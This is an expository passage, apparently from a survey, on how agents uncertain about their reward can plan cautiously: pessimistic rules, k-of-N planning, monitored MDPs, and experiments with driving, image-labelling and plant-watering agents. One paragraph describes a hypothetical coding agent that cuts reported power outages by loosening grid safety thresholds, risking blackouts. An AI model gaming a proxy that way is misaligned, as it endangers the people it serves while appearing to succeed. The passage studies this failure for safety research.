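Each pessimistic rule has an optimistic counterpart. An agent can maximise its best case or the average of its k highest returns, or it can add the variance term as a bonus instead of subtracting it. The optimistic exponential rule is τ ln(mean of e^(Jᵢ/τ)). These rules cause risk-taking if the example is reversed, so that eight hypotheses give −3 for driving on and two give +3. The mean is −1.8, but the best-case rule still scores driving on at +3. The optimistic exponential rule scores it at 1.40 with τ = 1, so the car drives on even though its hypotheses give harm a probability of 80%.

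Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic formula from a Bayesian argument. They treat e^(r/τ), with the reward r shifted so that its maximum is zero, as the probability that an answer is optimal, then average over the uncertainty about r. An agent can therefore use Bayesian reasoning about its reward and still take more risks as its uncertainty grows. Optimism can be useful for an agent that receives rewards and learns from its mistakes, but the car cannot do this after training.

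### Where zero lies and how large a unit is

Adding the same number to the value of every action under one hypothesis does not change which action is best under that hypothesis. Demonstrations and comparisons therefore often do not determine this number, and neither does a proxy reward if the agent uses it only as evidence of good behaviour. The number does not affect which action is best under the mean rule, because it shifts every action's score equally, but it can change which action is best under the worst-case rule. In the last two rows of the table, the second action's value has been subtracted from the values of both actions under each hypothesis.

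| Action | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| First, measured from the second | 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second, measured from itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

With the original values, the worst-case rule picks the first action. If values are measured relative to the second action instead, it picks the second, although A and B still rank the actions as before. The regret rule picks the first action both times, since regret depends only on differences within a hypothesis. But regret also depends on the units. If all values under B were eight times as large, the first action's largest regret would be 8 and the second's would still be 7, so the rule would pick the second action.

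An agent that plans for the worst case therefore needs a *reference point* that has the same value under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. If the starting state always has a value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features from training have a value of zero, the robot tends to look for a route like those it would have taken in training. The third reference point is a measure of all the routes available under each hypothesis, so the robot looks for one that compares well with the alternatives. Training features worked best in their preliminary test. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant that a familiar kind of route usually still existed, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

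Mohammedalamen and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their networks learn from numerical rewards. Every network assigns +1 to a clear road cell, which fixes both the zero and the unit of the reward scale.

### One hypothesis for the whole route, or one per step

A planner can choose the worst reward hypothesis once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of swamp. Under one hypothesis, lava gives a reward of −10 and swamp gives 0, and under the other, these values are swapped. The route's return is −10 under both hypotheses, so its worst case is −10 if one hypothesis must apply throughout. If the planner instead takes the minimum at each step, the route scores −20, which is lower than its return under either hypothesis.

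The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust in the preliminary test of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suggest this is because the planner has only a limited sample of hypotheses. Suppose that lava is harmful in 10% of hypotheses and swamp in an independent 10%. A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one hypothesis in which lava is harmful, but only an 18% chance of including one in which both are. A planner that judges the whole route by a single hypothesis will therefore often underestimate the danger of crossing both, whereas the step-by-step planner can use one hypothesis for lava and another for swamp. Step-by-step scores also add up along the route like ordinary rewards, so standard planning methods still work.

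### The k-of-N rule

The k-of-N rule, which Chen and Bowling introduced and Mohammedalamen and colleagues use for their car, chooses the worst-case hypotheses once for a whole policy. It draws N hypotheses from the belief, computes the policy's return under each, and averages the k lowest returns. The policy's score is the expected value of this average over all possible draws.

Drawing one hypothesis and keeping it (1-of-1) gives the mean. With k = 1, a larger N moves the rule towards the worst case. If k and N grow in a fixed ratio, the rule approaches CVaR at the fraction k/N. In the example, the score for driving on is 0.84 under 1-of-2 and 0.61 under 5-of-10, compared with 0.6 under CVaR over the worst half.

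A small draw from the ensemble can miss rare hypotheses. Suppose only 2% of a large ensemble's members predict harm. The chance that a draw of 20 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. If driving on still returns −3 under these hypotheses and +3 under the rest, its score under 1-of-20 is about 1.0, roughly the same as the score for avoiding the obstacle. A worst-case rule over the full ensemble would clearly favour avoiding it. A draw would need 149 members to have a 95% chance of including a hypothesis that predicts harm.

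Chen and Bowling turn the k-of-N rule into a game. The game randomly draws N possible environments, an adversary keeps the k that are worst for the agent's policy, and the game randomly picks one of those. The agent acts without seeing any of this. Its best strategy in the game is also the best policy under the rule, so algorithms for games with hidden information can find it. They use counterfactual regret minimisation, which became known for solving very large games of this kind.

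### How regret matching finds the policy

The version for the car begins with any policy and keeps a running total for each action in each state, starting at zero. It then repeats six steps:

1. Draw N reward networks from the ensemble.
2. Calculate the current policy's return under each of them.
3. Average the k networks with the lowest returns into a single reward function.
4. In each state, calculate how much better or worse it would be, under this reward function, to take each action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout. The difference is the regret for not having taken that action.
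5. Add these regrets to the running totals.
6. Make each action's new probability proportional to its total, and give probability zero to actions with negative totals.

The last step is called *regret matching*. If the example is treated as a single decision with k = 5 and N = 10, every draw contains all ten hypotheses. The car initially drives on half the time. The five worst hypotheses are the two harmful ones and three others. Across these five, the average return is 0.6 for driving on and the policy's average return is 0.8, so the regret is −0.2 for driving on and +0.2 for avoiding the obstacle. The new policy therefore always avoids it.

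This is the right answer for k = 5, but the algorithm does not settle on it. A car that always avoids the obstacle earns 1 under every hypothesis, so all the hypotheses tie. If the algorithm breaks the tie at random, driving on has an expected average return of 1.8 under the five hypotheses it picks. The totals then become 0.6 for driving on and 0.2 for avoiding, and the car drives on 75% of the time. The harmful hypotheses then rank lowest again, and the next updates push the car back towards avoiding the obstacle.

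Because the policy can swing in this way, the convergence theorem of Mohammedalamen and colleagues covers the best policy in the sequence and, with a weaker bound, one picked at random. Suppose rewards lie between −U and U, there are A actions, and the algorithm runs for T iterations. With probability 1 − p, the best policy's score is within ε of the highest possible, where

ε = 2U√(A/T)/(1 − γ) + 4U√(2 ln(1/p)/T)

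Returns here are multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts them on the same scale as single rewards. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

The bound is far too loose to be useful for the driving experiment. With U = 9, five actions, γ = 0.99, 100 iterations and p = 5%, ε is about 411, although every return must lie between −9 and 9. Reducing ε to 1 would take about 17 million iterations. The policies' scores levelled off quickly and varied little between runs, which is better evidence than the bound. Planning also took little computation compared with building the belief. Training the 2,000 networks took about 833 processor hours, while 100 iterations of the algorithm took about three minutes.

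### Why the algorithm needs known transitions

The algorithm reduces regret in each state separately, but the theorem is about the return of a whole policy. The performance difference lemma connects the two. It states that the return a policy gives up relative to a competitor equals a weighted average of its regrets in individual states, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where each state is weighted by how often the competitor visits it. If transitions are known, these weights are the same in every iteration, so small total regrets in each state guarantee a small total regret for the policy. If each iteration also drew new transitions, the weights would change between iterations and the argument would fail.

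Uncertain transitions also give the agent a reason to use memory, as in the epistemic POMDP, because a skid earlier in the episode is evidence that the road is icy. Chen and Bowling's general method therefore allows policies that depend on the full history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. If only the rewards are uncertain and the agent never sees them after training, its history contains no evidence about them, so it needs only the current state.

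Even with known transitions, the car's algorithm stores a total for every action in every state and calculates returns exactly. Mohammedalamen and colleagues consider both to be critical limitations and suggest scaling up with approximations from related work on games.

### Combining the mean with the worst cases

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL) is a method for agents that learn a posterior over rewards from demonstrations. It maximises

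λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ lies between 0 and 1. In the car example, CVaR over the worst 20% is −3 for driving on, so driving on scores 1.8λ − 3(1 − λ). This exceeds 1 only if λ is above 0.83. At λ = 0.5, each of the two harmful hypotheses has a weight of 30% in the score and each of the others 5%.

BROIL can also score a policy by how much it earns relative to the demonstrator under each hypothesis. Any constant added to all returns under a hypothesis then cancels out, so it no longer matters that the hypotheses have no fixed zero. The cautious choice under this score is to behave like the demonstrator. With known transitions and a finite set of hypotheses, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming. PG-BROIL, a later version, trains a neural network policy by gradient steps and estimates its returns from simulated episodes, so it does not need a list of all states.

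### Worst cases among correlated rewards

The method of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, limits the possible rewards by their correlation ρ with the proxy under a trusted reference policy. It also gives all the candidate rewards the same mean and standard deviation under that policy, which settles the zero and the unit. With the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, a policy's worst-case return is

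ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the policy's return under the proxy, scaled in the same way. χ² measures how much the policy differs from the reference policy in how often it visits each situation.

Suppose the reference policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four situations, and the proxy is +1 in two of them and −1 in the others. A new policy could divide its time equally between the two +1 situations or spend all of it in one. Either way, its proxy return is 1. If it uses both situations, χ² is 1, the penalty disappears, and the worst case at ρ = 0.8 is 0.8. If it uses only one, χ² is 3 and the worst case is about −0.05. The correlation limits how wrong the proxy can be about both situations together, but the proxy could still be badly wrong about one of them. The reference policy has a return of 0 under every candidate reward, so concentrating on a single situation could turn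 out worse than keeping the reference policy.

An existing method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return, so it penalises both policies in this example. In experiments in five environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns, as well as higher and less variable average returns over a wide range of correlations.

### Uncertainty as a reason for variety

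Pessimistic rules favour an action that is acceptable under most hypotheses. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use uncertainty about the reward to encourage variety. Their rule draws several actions from the policy and one reward function from the belief, then counts only the reward of the best action under that function. They prove that if each of m equally likely reward functions rewards a different single action, the best policy under this rule chooses each of those actions with probability 1/m. This holds whenever the rule draws at least two actions. Maximising the mean reward would not favour this mixture over always choosing one of the actions.

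The rule suits a language model that offers a user several answers, because one good answer can be enough. It would be dangerous for the car, which cannot undo a collision. With two draws per decision in the original example, the best policy under this rule drives into the obstacle two thirds of the time, because the rule does not penalise a collision when the other draw avoids the obstacle.

### Whether pessimism leads to paralysis

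Pessimistic rules can make an agent do nothing, which is a common objection to them. Whether this happens depends on what else the agent can do and on how pessimistic it is. As the first section noted, the car does not stop while a clear lane offers a higher and equally certain return. If the other lane is blocked, the car can only drive on or stop, and stopping returns 0 under all ten hypotheses. The worst-case rule then makes it stop. Averaging the k lowest returns makes it stop for k up to 3, leaves it indifferent at k = 4 and makes it drive on from k = 5.

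Stopping is attractive here only because it has the same value under every hypothesis. If some hypotheses included the danger of being stationary on a motorway, a pessimistic rule would count that against stopping. Some designs, by contrast, build in a preference for inaction. A robot that measures all rewards relative to its starting state has a reason to stay there, and a variance penalty can make an agent refuse an option that is at least as good as the alternative under every hypothesis.

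Doing little is sometimes better than maximising a proxy reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an agent that maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing the number of power cuts. Most cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that did nothing would have left the grid running as well as before.

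They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent does worse than a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information. This theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, or at least none about those outside a group of similar outcomes. They also prove that, for some proxies containing very little information, an agent that optimises only to a limited extent does better than a policy chosen without that knowledge. This second theorem shows that a useful intermediate level of optimisation exists, but not how a designer could find it. Neither theorem is about pessimistic rules, so they support restraint in general without showing that worst-case planning gives the right amount of it.

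An agent can also become less cautious if it receives feedback. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies an agent that sees a new input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or carries out an existing policy. The reward for acting has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily bad, and no mentor is available. The agent acts only within a trusted region, and abstains even there if its evidence already shows that acting would be harmful. If inputs come independently from one distribution and similar inputs have similar rewards, the agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Its average regret per round therefore approaches zero, which would be impossible if it kept abstaining where acting was clearly better. The car in the driving task gets no such feedback, so it cannot discover that an obstacle on the road is harmless.

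## Experiments on learned caution: unfamiliar images, driving and plant watering

A pessimistic rule can make an agent careful only if some of its reward hypotheses predict harm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested whether neural networks trained only on familiar rewards would provide such hypotheses, without any information about which actions are safe. They designed a series of tasks in which the safe behaviour becomes harder to find. For each task, they trained 2,000 reward networks on familiar situations and then used the k-of-N rule to plan in new ones. The algorithm ran for 100 rounds with at most 20 networks in each, so it never had to reuse a network. The most pessimistic setting, 1-of-20, improves the policy under the worst network in each draw, while 10-of-10 amounts to averaging. As a baseline, they planned with each network alone and averaged the results.

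### Asking for help with a picture of a shoe

The first task uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The agent sees an image and picks one of eleven actions. Ten stand for the digits and earn 1 if they match the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers treat as asking for help, always earns 0.25. The agent sees only the actions' numbers, so it has to learn from the rewards that the eleventh is different. Each image requires a separate decision, which has no later consequences.

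After training, the agent receives pictures of clothing or letters. Asking for help makes sense when the picture shows a shoe, because it is the only action whose reward never depended on the picture. An agent with a single network rarely asks, since the network has ten chances to overestimate a label's reward, and one prediction above 0.25 is enough to make the agent choose a label instead. The 1-of-20 agent asks for help much more often, but how often depends on whether it plans for the whole collection of new images or for each image separately.

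| New images | Share with a request for help, planning for all images together | Planning for one image at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |

The gap arises because the two versions pick different networks as the worst. For one image, the worst network is the one that predicts the lowest reward for the agent's choice on that image. For 10,000 clothing images together, it is the one with the lowest average prediction, which may still be high for any particular image. Suppose each network predicts a reward of either 0.8 or 0 for some label, with equal chances and independently for each image. For one image, the worst of 20 networks almost certainly predicts 0, so asking for help looks better. Over 10,000 images, every network's average is close to 0.4, so the worst of 20 is hardly lower than the rest and the agent keeps guessing. The 89% figure is more relevant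 to a robot that meets one strange object, since this resembles the single-image case, but the robot would have to plan again for each new object.

The networks often agreed on letters that resemble digits. When planning for one image, the 1-of-20 agent labelled nearly every O as a zero and about 80% of S's as fives, while it asked for help with about 90% of E's and F's. Ensemble disagreement measures how far an image is from what the networks can interpret, which is not quite the same as whether that kind of image occurred in training. Nobody defined rewards for letters, so labelling an O as a zero is not clearly a mistake here. But if a real danger looked like something harmless, the networks would agree in the same way and the agent would miss the danger.

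The agent's caution also depends on how much help is worth. The next table shows how the 1-of-20 agent behaves on familiar test digits when it again plans for one image at a time.

| Reward for asking | Correct digit | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 96.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 7.6% |

With averaging, the share of correct digits was at least 99.1% in all three cases. On the new images, cautious agents asked for help less often when the reward for asking was 0.1 and almost always when it was 0.5. A designer therefore influences the agent's caution both by choosing k and N and by setting the reward for the safe option.

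### When no action is always safe

A designer could solve the first task by detecting unfamiliar images and programming the agent to ask for help with them. In the second task there is no help action. Choosing digit a earns a + 1 if it is right and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong, so a nine can earn 10 or lose 1.22, while a zero can earn 1 or lose only 0.22. A blind guess has the same expected reward whichever digit the agent names:

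0.1 × (a + 1) − 0.9 × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1

All guesses are equally good for an agent that maximises average reward, but a cautious agent should name low digits. On clothing images, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents named lower digits on average than the agents that averaged or used a single network. On letters, the differences were smaller when the agents planned for all images together, but the methods ranked in the same order.

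The third task restores the help action and adds a signal to the input that shows whether help is available. If it is, asking gives a reward of 0.05, which is better than any wrong label and worse than any right one. If it isn't, asking gives −1.22, the same as the worst mistake. With new images, the cautious agents often asked for help when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and named low digits instead. They had learned this from rewards for familiar digits, so the ensemble had carried over to new images both the value of help and its dependence on the signal.

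This task also shows a drawback that was small in the first task. The table again covers familiar digits and planning for one image at a time.

| Rule | Correct, help available | Asks, help available | Correct, help unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 99.3% | under 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 5-of-10 | 98.8% | under 0.1% | 99.1% |
| 1-of-10 | 90.7% | 3.3% | 92.2% |
| 1-of-20 | 84.1% | 10.4% | 88.5% |

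When help was unavailable, the 1-of-20 agent mislabelled more than one familiar digit in ten, although its networks could recognise nearly all of them. This is probably because high digits now carry large penalties. If one of the 20 networks gives an uncertain prediction for a nine, the agent may choose a wrong answer with a smaller penalty. The version that planned for all images together largely avoided this and labelled about 97.5% correctly, but it was also less cautious on new images.

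### Why an inexperienced agent may not be cautious

Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training images. They added random noise to the rewards so that one example would not be enough to learn the value of asking for help. With 1% of the images, about 600, lowering k did not make the agent ask for help more often with unfamiliar pictures, although one might expect the agent with the least experience, and so the most uncertainty, to be the most cautious. With 10%, lowering k had a stronger effect than with the full set.

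Their explanation is that the networks first have to learn that asking for help earns a small but steady reward. Until the networks agree on this, asking is one more uncertain action, and a pessimistic agent has no safe action to fall back on. An agent learns this caution from familiar situations, so one that has seen few of them may lack it when it knows least. The effect may be stronger at 10% because the networks already agreed about asking for help but still disagreed more about the labels than networks with all the data.

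These conditions differed in the amount of training as well as the amount of data. The networks made 10,000 passes through the smallest dataset and 100 through the largest. Given the batch sizes, networks trained on the smallest dataset had roughly eight times as many weight updates. Networks that train on the same 600 noisy rewards so many times may memorise the noise, so some of the missing caution could come from overtraining.

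### Slower driving on a road with unfamiliar obstacles

The driving task from the first section adds planning. The 2,000 networks learned from a complete list of the transitions and rewards in the training world, which has obstacles only on the shoulders. To plan for the road with obstacles, the researchers drew 20 networks in each round and set k to 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20.

They recorded three quantities: the car's speed, how often it hit an obstacle, and its speed when it did. All three are discounted averages with γ = 0.99, so the first 100 steps account for about 63% of the total weight. Cars with more pessimistic rules drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and were moving more slowly when they hit one. Cars that planned with the average of the networks drove at full speed almost all the time, as they had in training.

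The difference comes from what the networks learned about collisions. All of them had learned that speed on a clear road earns more reward, but only some also applied the penalty for shoulder collisions to collisions on the road. Averaged across the networks, the gain from speed outweighed the predicted harm. With a small k, the networks that predict the most harm determine the policy.

Slowing down takes more pessimism than steering around an obstacle. At speed 3, the car crosses one cell per step that it has not seen in advance. Suppose that cell contains an obstacle with probability q, and that a collision on the road gives a reward of x per unit of speed, as in the earlier sections. Slowing to speed 2 gives up 1 point per step and avoids an expected loss of 3q × (−x). This raises expected reward when q is above about 17% if x is −2, or above about 42% if x is −0.8. Steering around a visible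 obstacle into a clear lane is worthwhile whenever x is below −1/3. A policy that responds to the most pessimistic networks can therefore slow down where a less pessimistic policy would only change lanes.

Some networks have to generalise the danger of collisions from the shoulder to the road, and the design of the experiment made this easier. The researchers split each image into four layers showing road, shoulder, car and obstacles before it reached a network, so an obstacle looked the same in its layer wherever it was. The networks also used convolutional filters, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. Both choices favour hypotheses in which a collision is bad anywhere, although neither labels on-road collisions as harmful.

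The results are better evidence of how the car behaves than of how well it performs. Because the new road has no defined reward, the researchers could not measure how much progress the car should have given up, or which k was best. If the red squares had been harmless patches of paint, the networks would have made the same predictions and the car would have slowed down just as much.

The researchers ran each driving setting five times and each image setting ten times, and the results varied little between runs. But every run drew on the same 2,000 networks in a different order, so the small variation shows only that the order matters little. It is weak evidence of how a new ensemble with another architecture or training procedure would perform. Each result also comes from the last policy in the sequence, which the convergence theorem from the previous section does not cover. The researchers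 report no comparison with other ways of using the same ensemble, such as a variance penalty. In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that other robust algorithms might work in place of k-of-N.

### A robot that sees only some of its rewards

Unlike the car, some agents keep learning after deployment but see only some of their rewards. A robot that waters house plants may get feedback while its owner is at home, but the plants still need water when the owner is away. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduced a model for such cases in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*.

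A *monitored Markov decision process* combines an ordinary environment with a monitor that determines when the agent sees the environment's reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, the robot may be able to request feedback for a small penalty. At each step the agent sees either the true reward or a symbol meaning that the reward is unobservable. It has to maximise the discounted sum of environment and monitor rewards, including the rewards it cannot see.

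Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied this problem in a 10 × 10 room with eight plants at random positions. The agent receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The plants start fully dry, and at each of the 100 steps in an episode there is a 5% chance that one of them dries out a little. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table like the one used in the driving experiment. The agent instead uses one neural network to predict rewards and another, a *Q-network*, to estimate the return from each action.

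In the first version, the robot can request to see its reward at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. The two simplest ways of handling missing rewards both fail. If the agent records a missing reward as 0, watering a dry plant appears to earn 0.8 with feedback and 0 without it, so the agent learns to request feedback all the time. If it ignores steps without a visible reward, it learns about watering only from steps with feedback and keeps requesting feedback whenever it waters. An agent that filled the gaps with predicted rewards learned to stop requesting feedback and came close to the best possible return. But when training continued past about 6 million steps, its performance fell and it began to request feedback again. The researchers suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn.

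In the next version, the robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the room and cannot request more. By the definition in the first section, this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot can observe rules out a reward function under which plants on the right should stay dry. The robot nevertheless watered the plants on both sides about equally well. Its network generalised as if similar plants had similar rewards, which was true here. The problem is still formally unsolvable, since the robot's observations would have been the same if this had been false.

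### Cacti on the wrong side of the room

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then made the assumption false by placing four cacti among the plants in the right half of the room, where the robot sees no rewards, and setting a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus. The robot receives each plant's type as three numbers, [1, 1, 0] for an ordinary plant and [0, 1, 1] for a cactus. Although it could tell them apart, it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants.

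A linear model of the reward shows how this can happen. Watering the floor, coded [0, 0, 0], earns −0.2, so a plant's three numbers must add 1.2 to bring the reward to 1. The model can fit this by giving a weight of 0.6 to each of the plant's two 1s and 0 to the third number. If it does, it predicts a reward of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for watering a cactus, which shares the middle 1. This prediction is positive, and the robot never observes the reward that would correct it.

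The researchers call this *overgeneralisation* and measure it with a ratio:

overgeneralisation ratio = mean squared reward error where rewards are hidden / mean squared reward error where they are visible

A ratio near 1 means the network predicts hidden rewards about as accurately as visible ones. The ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013 in the room without cacti and 2.05 billion with cacti.

The second number is large mainly because its denominator, the error on visible rewards, is tiny. If further training lowered that error from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ while the error on hidden rewards stayed at 0.2, the ratio would rise from 2,000 to 20 million, though the robot would treat cacti as before. The reported margin of error for the cactus room is 6.83 × 10¹³, more than 30,000 times the ratio, so the figure supports only the conclusion that the error on hidden rewards was much larger than the error on visible ones.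 The error on cacti alone would describe the failure better. A ratio near 1 can also be misleading, because a network that predicted both kinds of reward equally badly would produce it.

### Watering plants of an unknown type

To reduce overgeneralisation, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained an ensemble of 500 reward networks and tested it in a "botanical garden". Ordinary plants and cacti now grow in both halves, so the robot can learn the value of each. The half without visible rewards also contains four plants of unknown types, drawn from five new codes.

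The plant-watering experiments use a different algorithm from the driving one. It draws N networks, averages their k lowest reward predictions for the current situation, and repeats this over 50 draws. The Q-network then learns from the resulting average as if it were the reward. This is the step-by-step pessimism described in the previous section. The method needs no table of states, and the robot can learn the effects of its actions by trying them, but the method lacks the driving algorithm's convergence guarantee.

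The linear model roughly shows what the visible rewards leave undetermined. Ordinary plants and cacti fix two sums of weights, so one weight remains free. If t is the weight on the middle number, the other two must be 1.2 − t and −0.8 − t. Networks tend towards small weights, and the smallest that fit these rewards have t = 0.13. The table compares the predictions from these weights with how often a robot with a single reward network watered each unknown type per episode.

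| Code | Predicted reward for watering | Prediction at t = 0.13 | Waterings per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 1 − t | 0.87 | 4.01 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 0.2 − t | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| [0, 1, 0] | t − 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| [1, 0, 1] | 0.2 − 2t | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| [0, 0, 1] | −1 − t | −1.13 | 0.00 |

This model puts the types in the right order, even though the real networks are not linear. It also fits the researchers' suggestion that the robot treats [1, 0, 0] as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. For [0, 0, 1], the real ensemble disagreed more than it did about familiar plants, yet no robot ever watered this type. A possible reason is that, in the linear model, watering looks worthwhile only when t is below −1, so the members can disagree widely about how bad watering is and still agree not to do it.

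The ensembles changed the robot's behaviour towards [1, 0, 0] the most. The figures are average waterings per episode over 30 runs.

| Type of plant | Single network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rewards visible | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, rewards hidden | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unknown type [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unknown type [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

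Under 1-of-10, the robot watered the [1, 0, 0] type about a fifth as often as with a single network, and it watered ordinary plants more often on both sides of the room. But about 85% of the reduction came from averaging, as it also appeared under the 10-of-10 rule, which has no aversion to risk. Single networks varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02 waterings, so "a fifth" is a rough figure and a few networks probably overrated this type by a wide margin. Averaging removes such individual errors, as it did with the false rewards in the two-room world of McKinney and colleagues.

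The garden experiment did not test whether caution would prevent the original failure. In the visible half of the garden, the robot had already seen that watering some plants is harmful, much as the car had already experienced collisions on the shoulder. In the earlier room, it had seen only plants that were good to water, and the researchers did not report how an ensemble would behave there. In the linear model, the networks would have learned no penalty that could carry over to a cactus, so only differences in their starting weights could make some of them predict harm from watering it.

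The right behaviour is unclear here, as it was on the car's new road, because the researchers report how often the robot watered each unknown type but not whether those plants needed water. If they did, the cautious robot let them dry out. Even if they did not, pessimism had a drawback, because 1-of-10 watered unknown plants 0.54 fewer times per episode than averaging did, but also watered ordinary plants 1.24 fewer times. If those ordinary plants were dry, each missed watering lost 1 point. Ignoring discounting, pessimism would then have earned more than averaging only if each watering of an unknown plant lost over 2.3 points, more than twice the penalty for a cactus. The confidence intervals for ordinary plants overlap slightly, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

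## Predicting collisions, blocking actions and asking for help

In the botanical garden, pessimism changed the robot's whole policy, so the robot watered fewer ordinary plants as well as fewer unknown ones. A designer can instead leave the policy unchanged and add a safeguard that acts only at certain moments, by warning of a collision, blocking an action or handing control to someone else. Such safeguards work without reward hypotheses but need a signal that separates dangerous moments from ordinary ones. In a new layout, that signal may fail along with the policy.

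### Blocking the step into lava

Kenton and colleagues ran an early test in their 5-by-5 lava grids. In the harder version, the agent saw only the cells around it and uncovered the map as it moved. It took the action for which its Q-network predicted the highest return. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, an agent with a single network entered the lava in some new layouts.

One remedy was to average the estimates of an ensemble of nine networks. In one new layout, one of the nine would have sent the agent into the lava, but the average did not. The other remedy was a *blocking classifier*, a separate network that predicts whether an action will immediately lead to a catastrophe. It learned from the agent's actions during training, each labelled by whether it had ended in lava. After training, the classifier checks the agent's preferred action. If the predicted probability of catastrophe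 is above a threshold, it blocks that action and checks the next-best one, and so on. If it blocks every action, the episode ends.

Both remedies reduced the number of layouts that ended in lava, even when the agent had trained on very few layouts. However, with more than 100 training layouts, agents with the classifier solved fewer new layouts than agents without it, possibly because it blocked too many harmless actions. The classifier also depends on the examples it learns from. The car from the first section has only hit obstacles on the shoulder, so its classifier would have no examples of collisions on the road.

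### A warning that comes after the jump

The same researchers then used a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only danger. They trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents by majority vote or averaging did not significantly reduce falls into lava.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid, the agent enters the lava immediately after choosing the wrong action. In CoinRun, it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and nothing it does in mid-air can prevent this. A classifier that recognises only the last action before a catastrophe would therefore not prevent the catastrophe by blocking that action.

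They therefore tested whether the agents could at least predict a fall and call a person. The warning score combines the five agents' estimates of future reward:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are the weights given to each. The researchers tested the score on 1,000 new levels. After training on 10 levels, adding the standard deviation to the score improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less after training on more levels, and less for predictions ten steps ahead, which were much harder with or without it.

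This limits how useful the warnings are. One step before a fall, the character is probably already in the air, where a person could not save it either. Warnings early enough to prevent the jump are less reliable.

### Distance sensors and policy scores

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published agents that follow directions such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table", on 1,839 episodes in unfamiliar simulated buildings. The simulator normally lets an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. With sliding allowed, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successful episodes included a collision. When obstacles stopped the agents instead, their success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

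The researchers used the stricter setting to compare signals that might predict a collision within the next three movements. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | AUROC across agents |
|---|---|
| The policy's own scores, such as how evenly it rates its options | 0.301 to 0.673 |
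| Distance to the nearest surface, from depth images | 0.759 to 0.832 |
| Whether the same movement has already failed in the same place | 0.862 to 0.981 |

An AUROC of 0.301 is informative if the designer knows to reverse the signal. But the signal's direction differed between agents, so a warning tuned on one agent might be backwards on another.

Movement history predicted collisions so well largely because agents that hit an obstacle often kept trying the same movement. For one agent, all 28,428 movements it flagged ended in a collision. But by design, it cannot predict the first collision in a place. Where the agents had not yet been stopped, depth still had an AUROC of 0.714 to 0.851, while the policy's scores were close to guessing for some agents and reached 0.645 at best.

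A depth-based safeguard works in new buildings because a distance of 5 cm means the same thing everywhere. It also relies on the designer's assumption that touching a surface is bad, so it would stop a robot in front of a harmless curtain but might let it drive into lava level with the floor.

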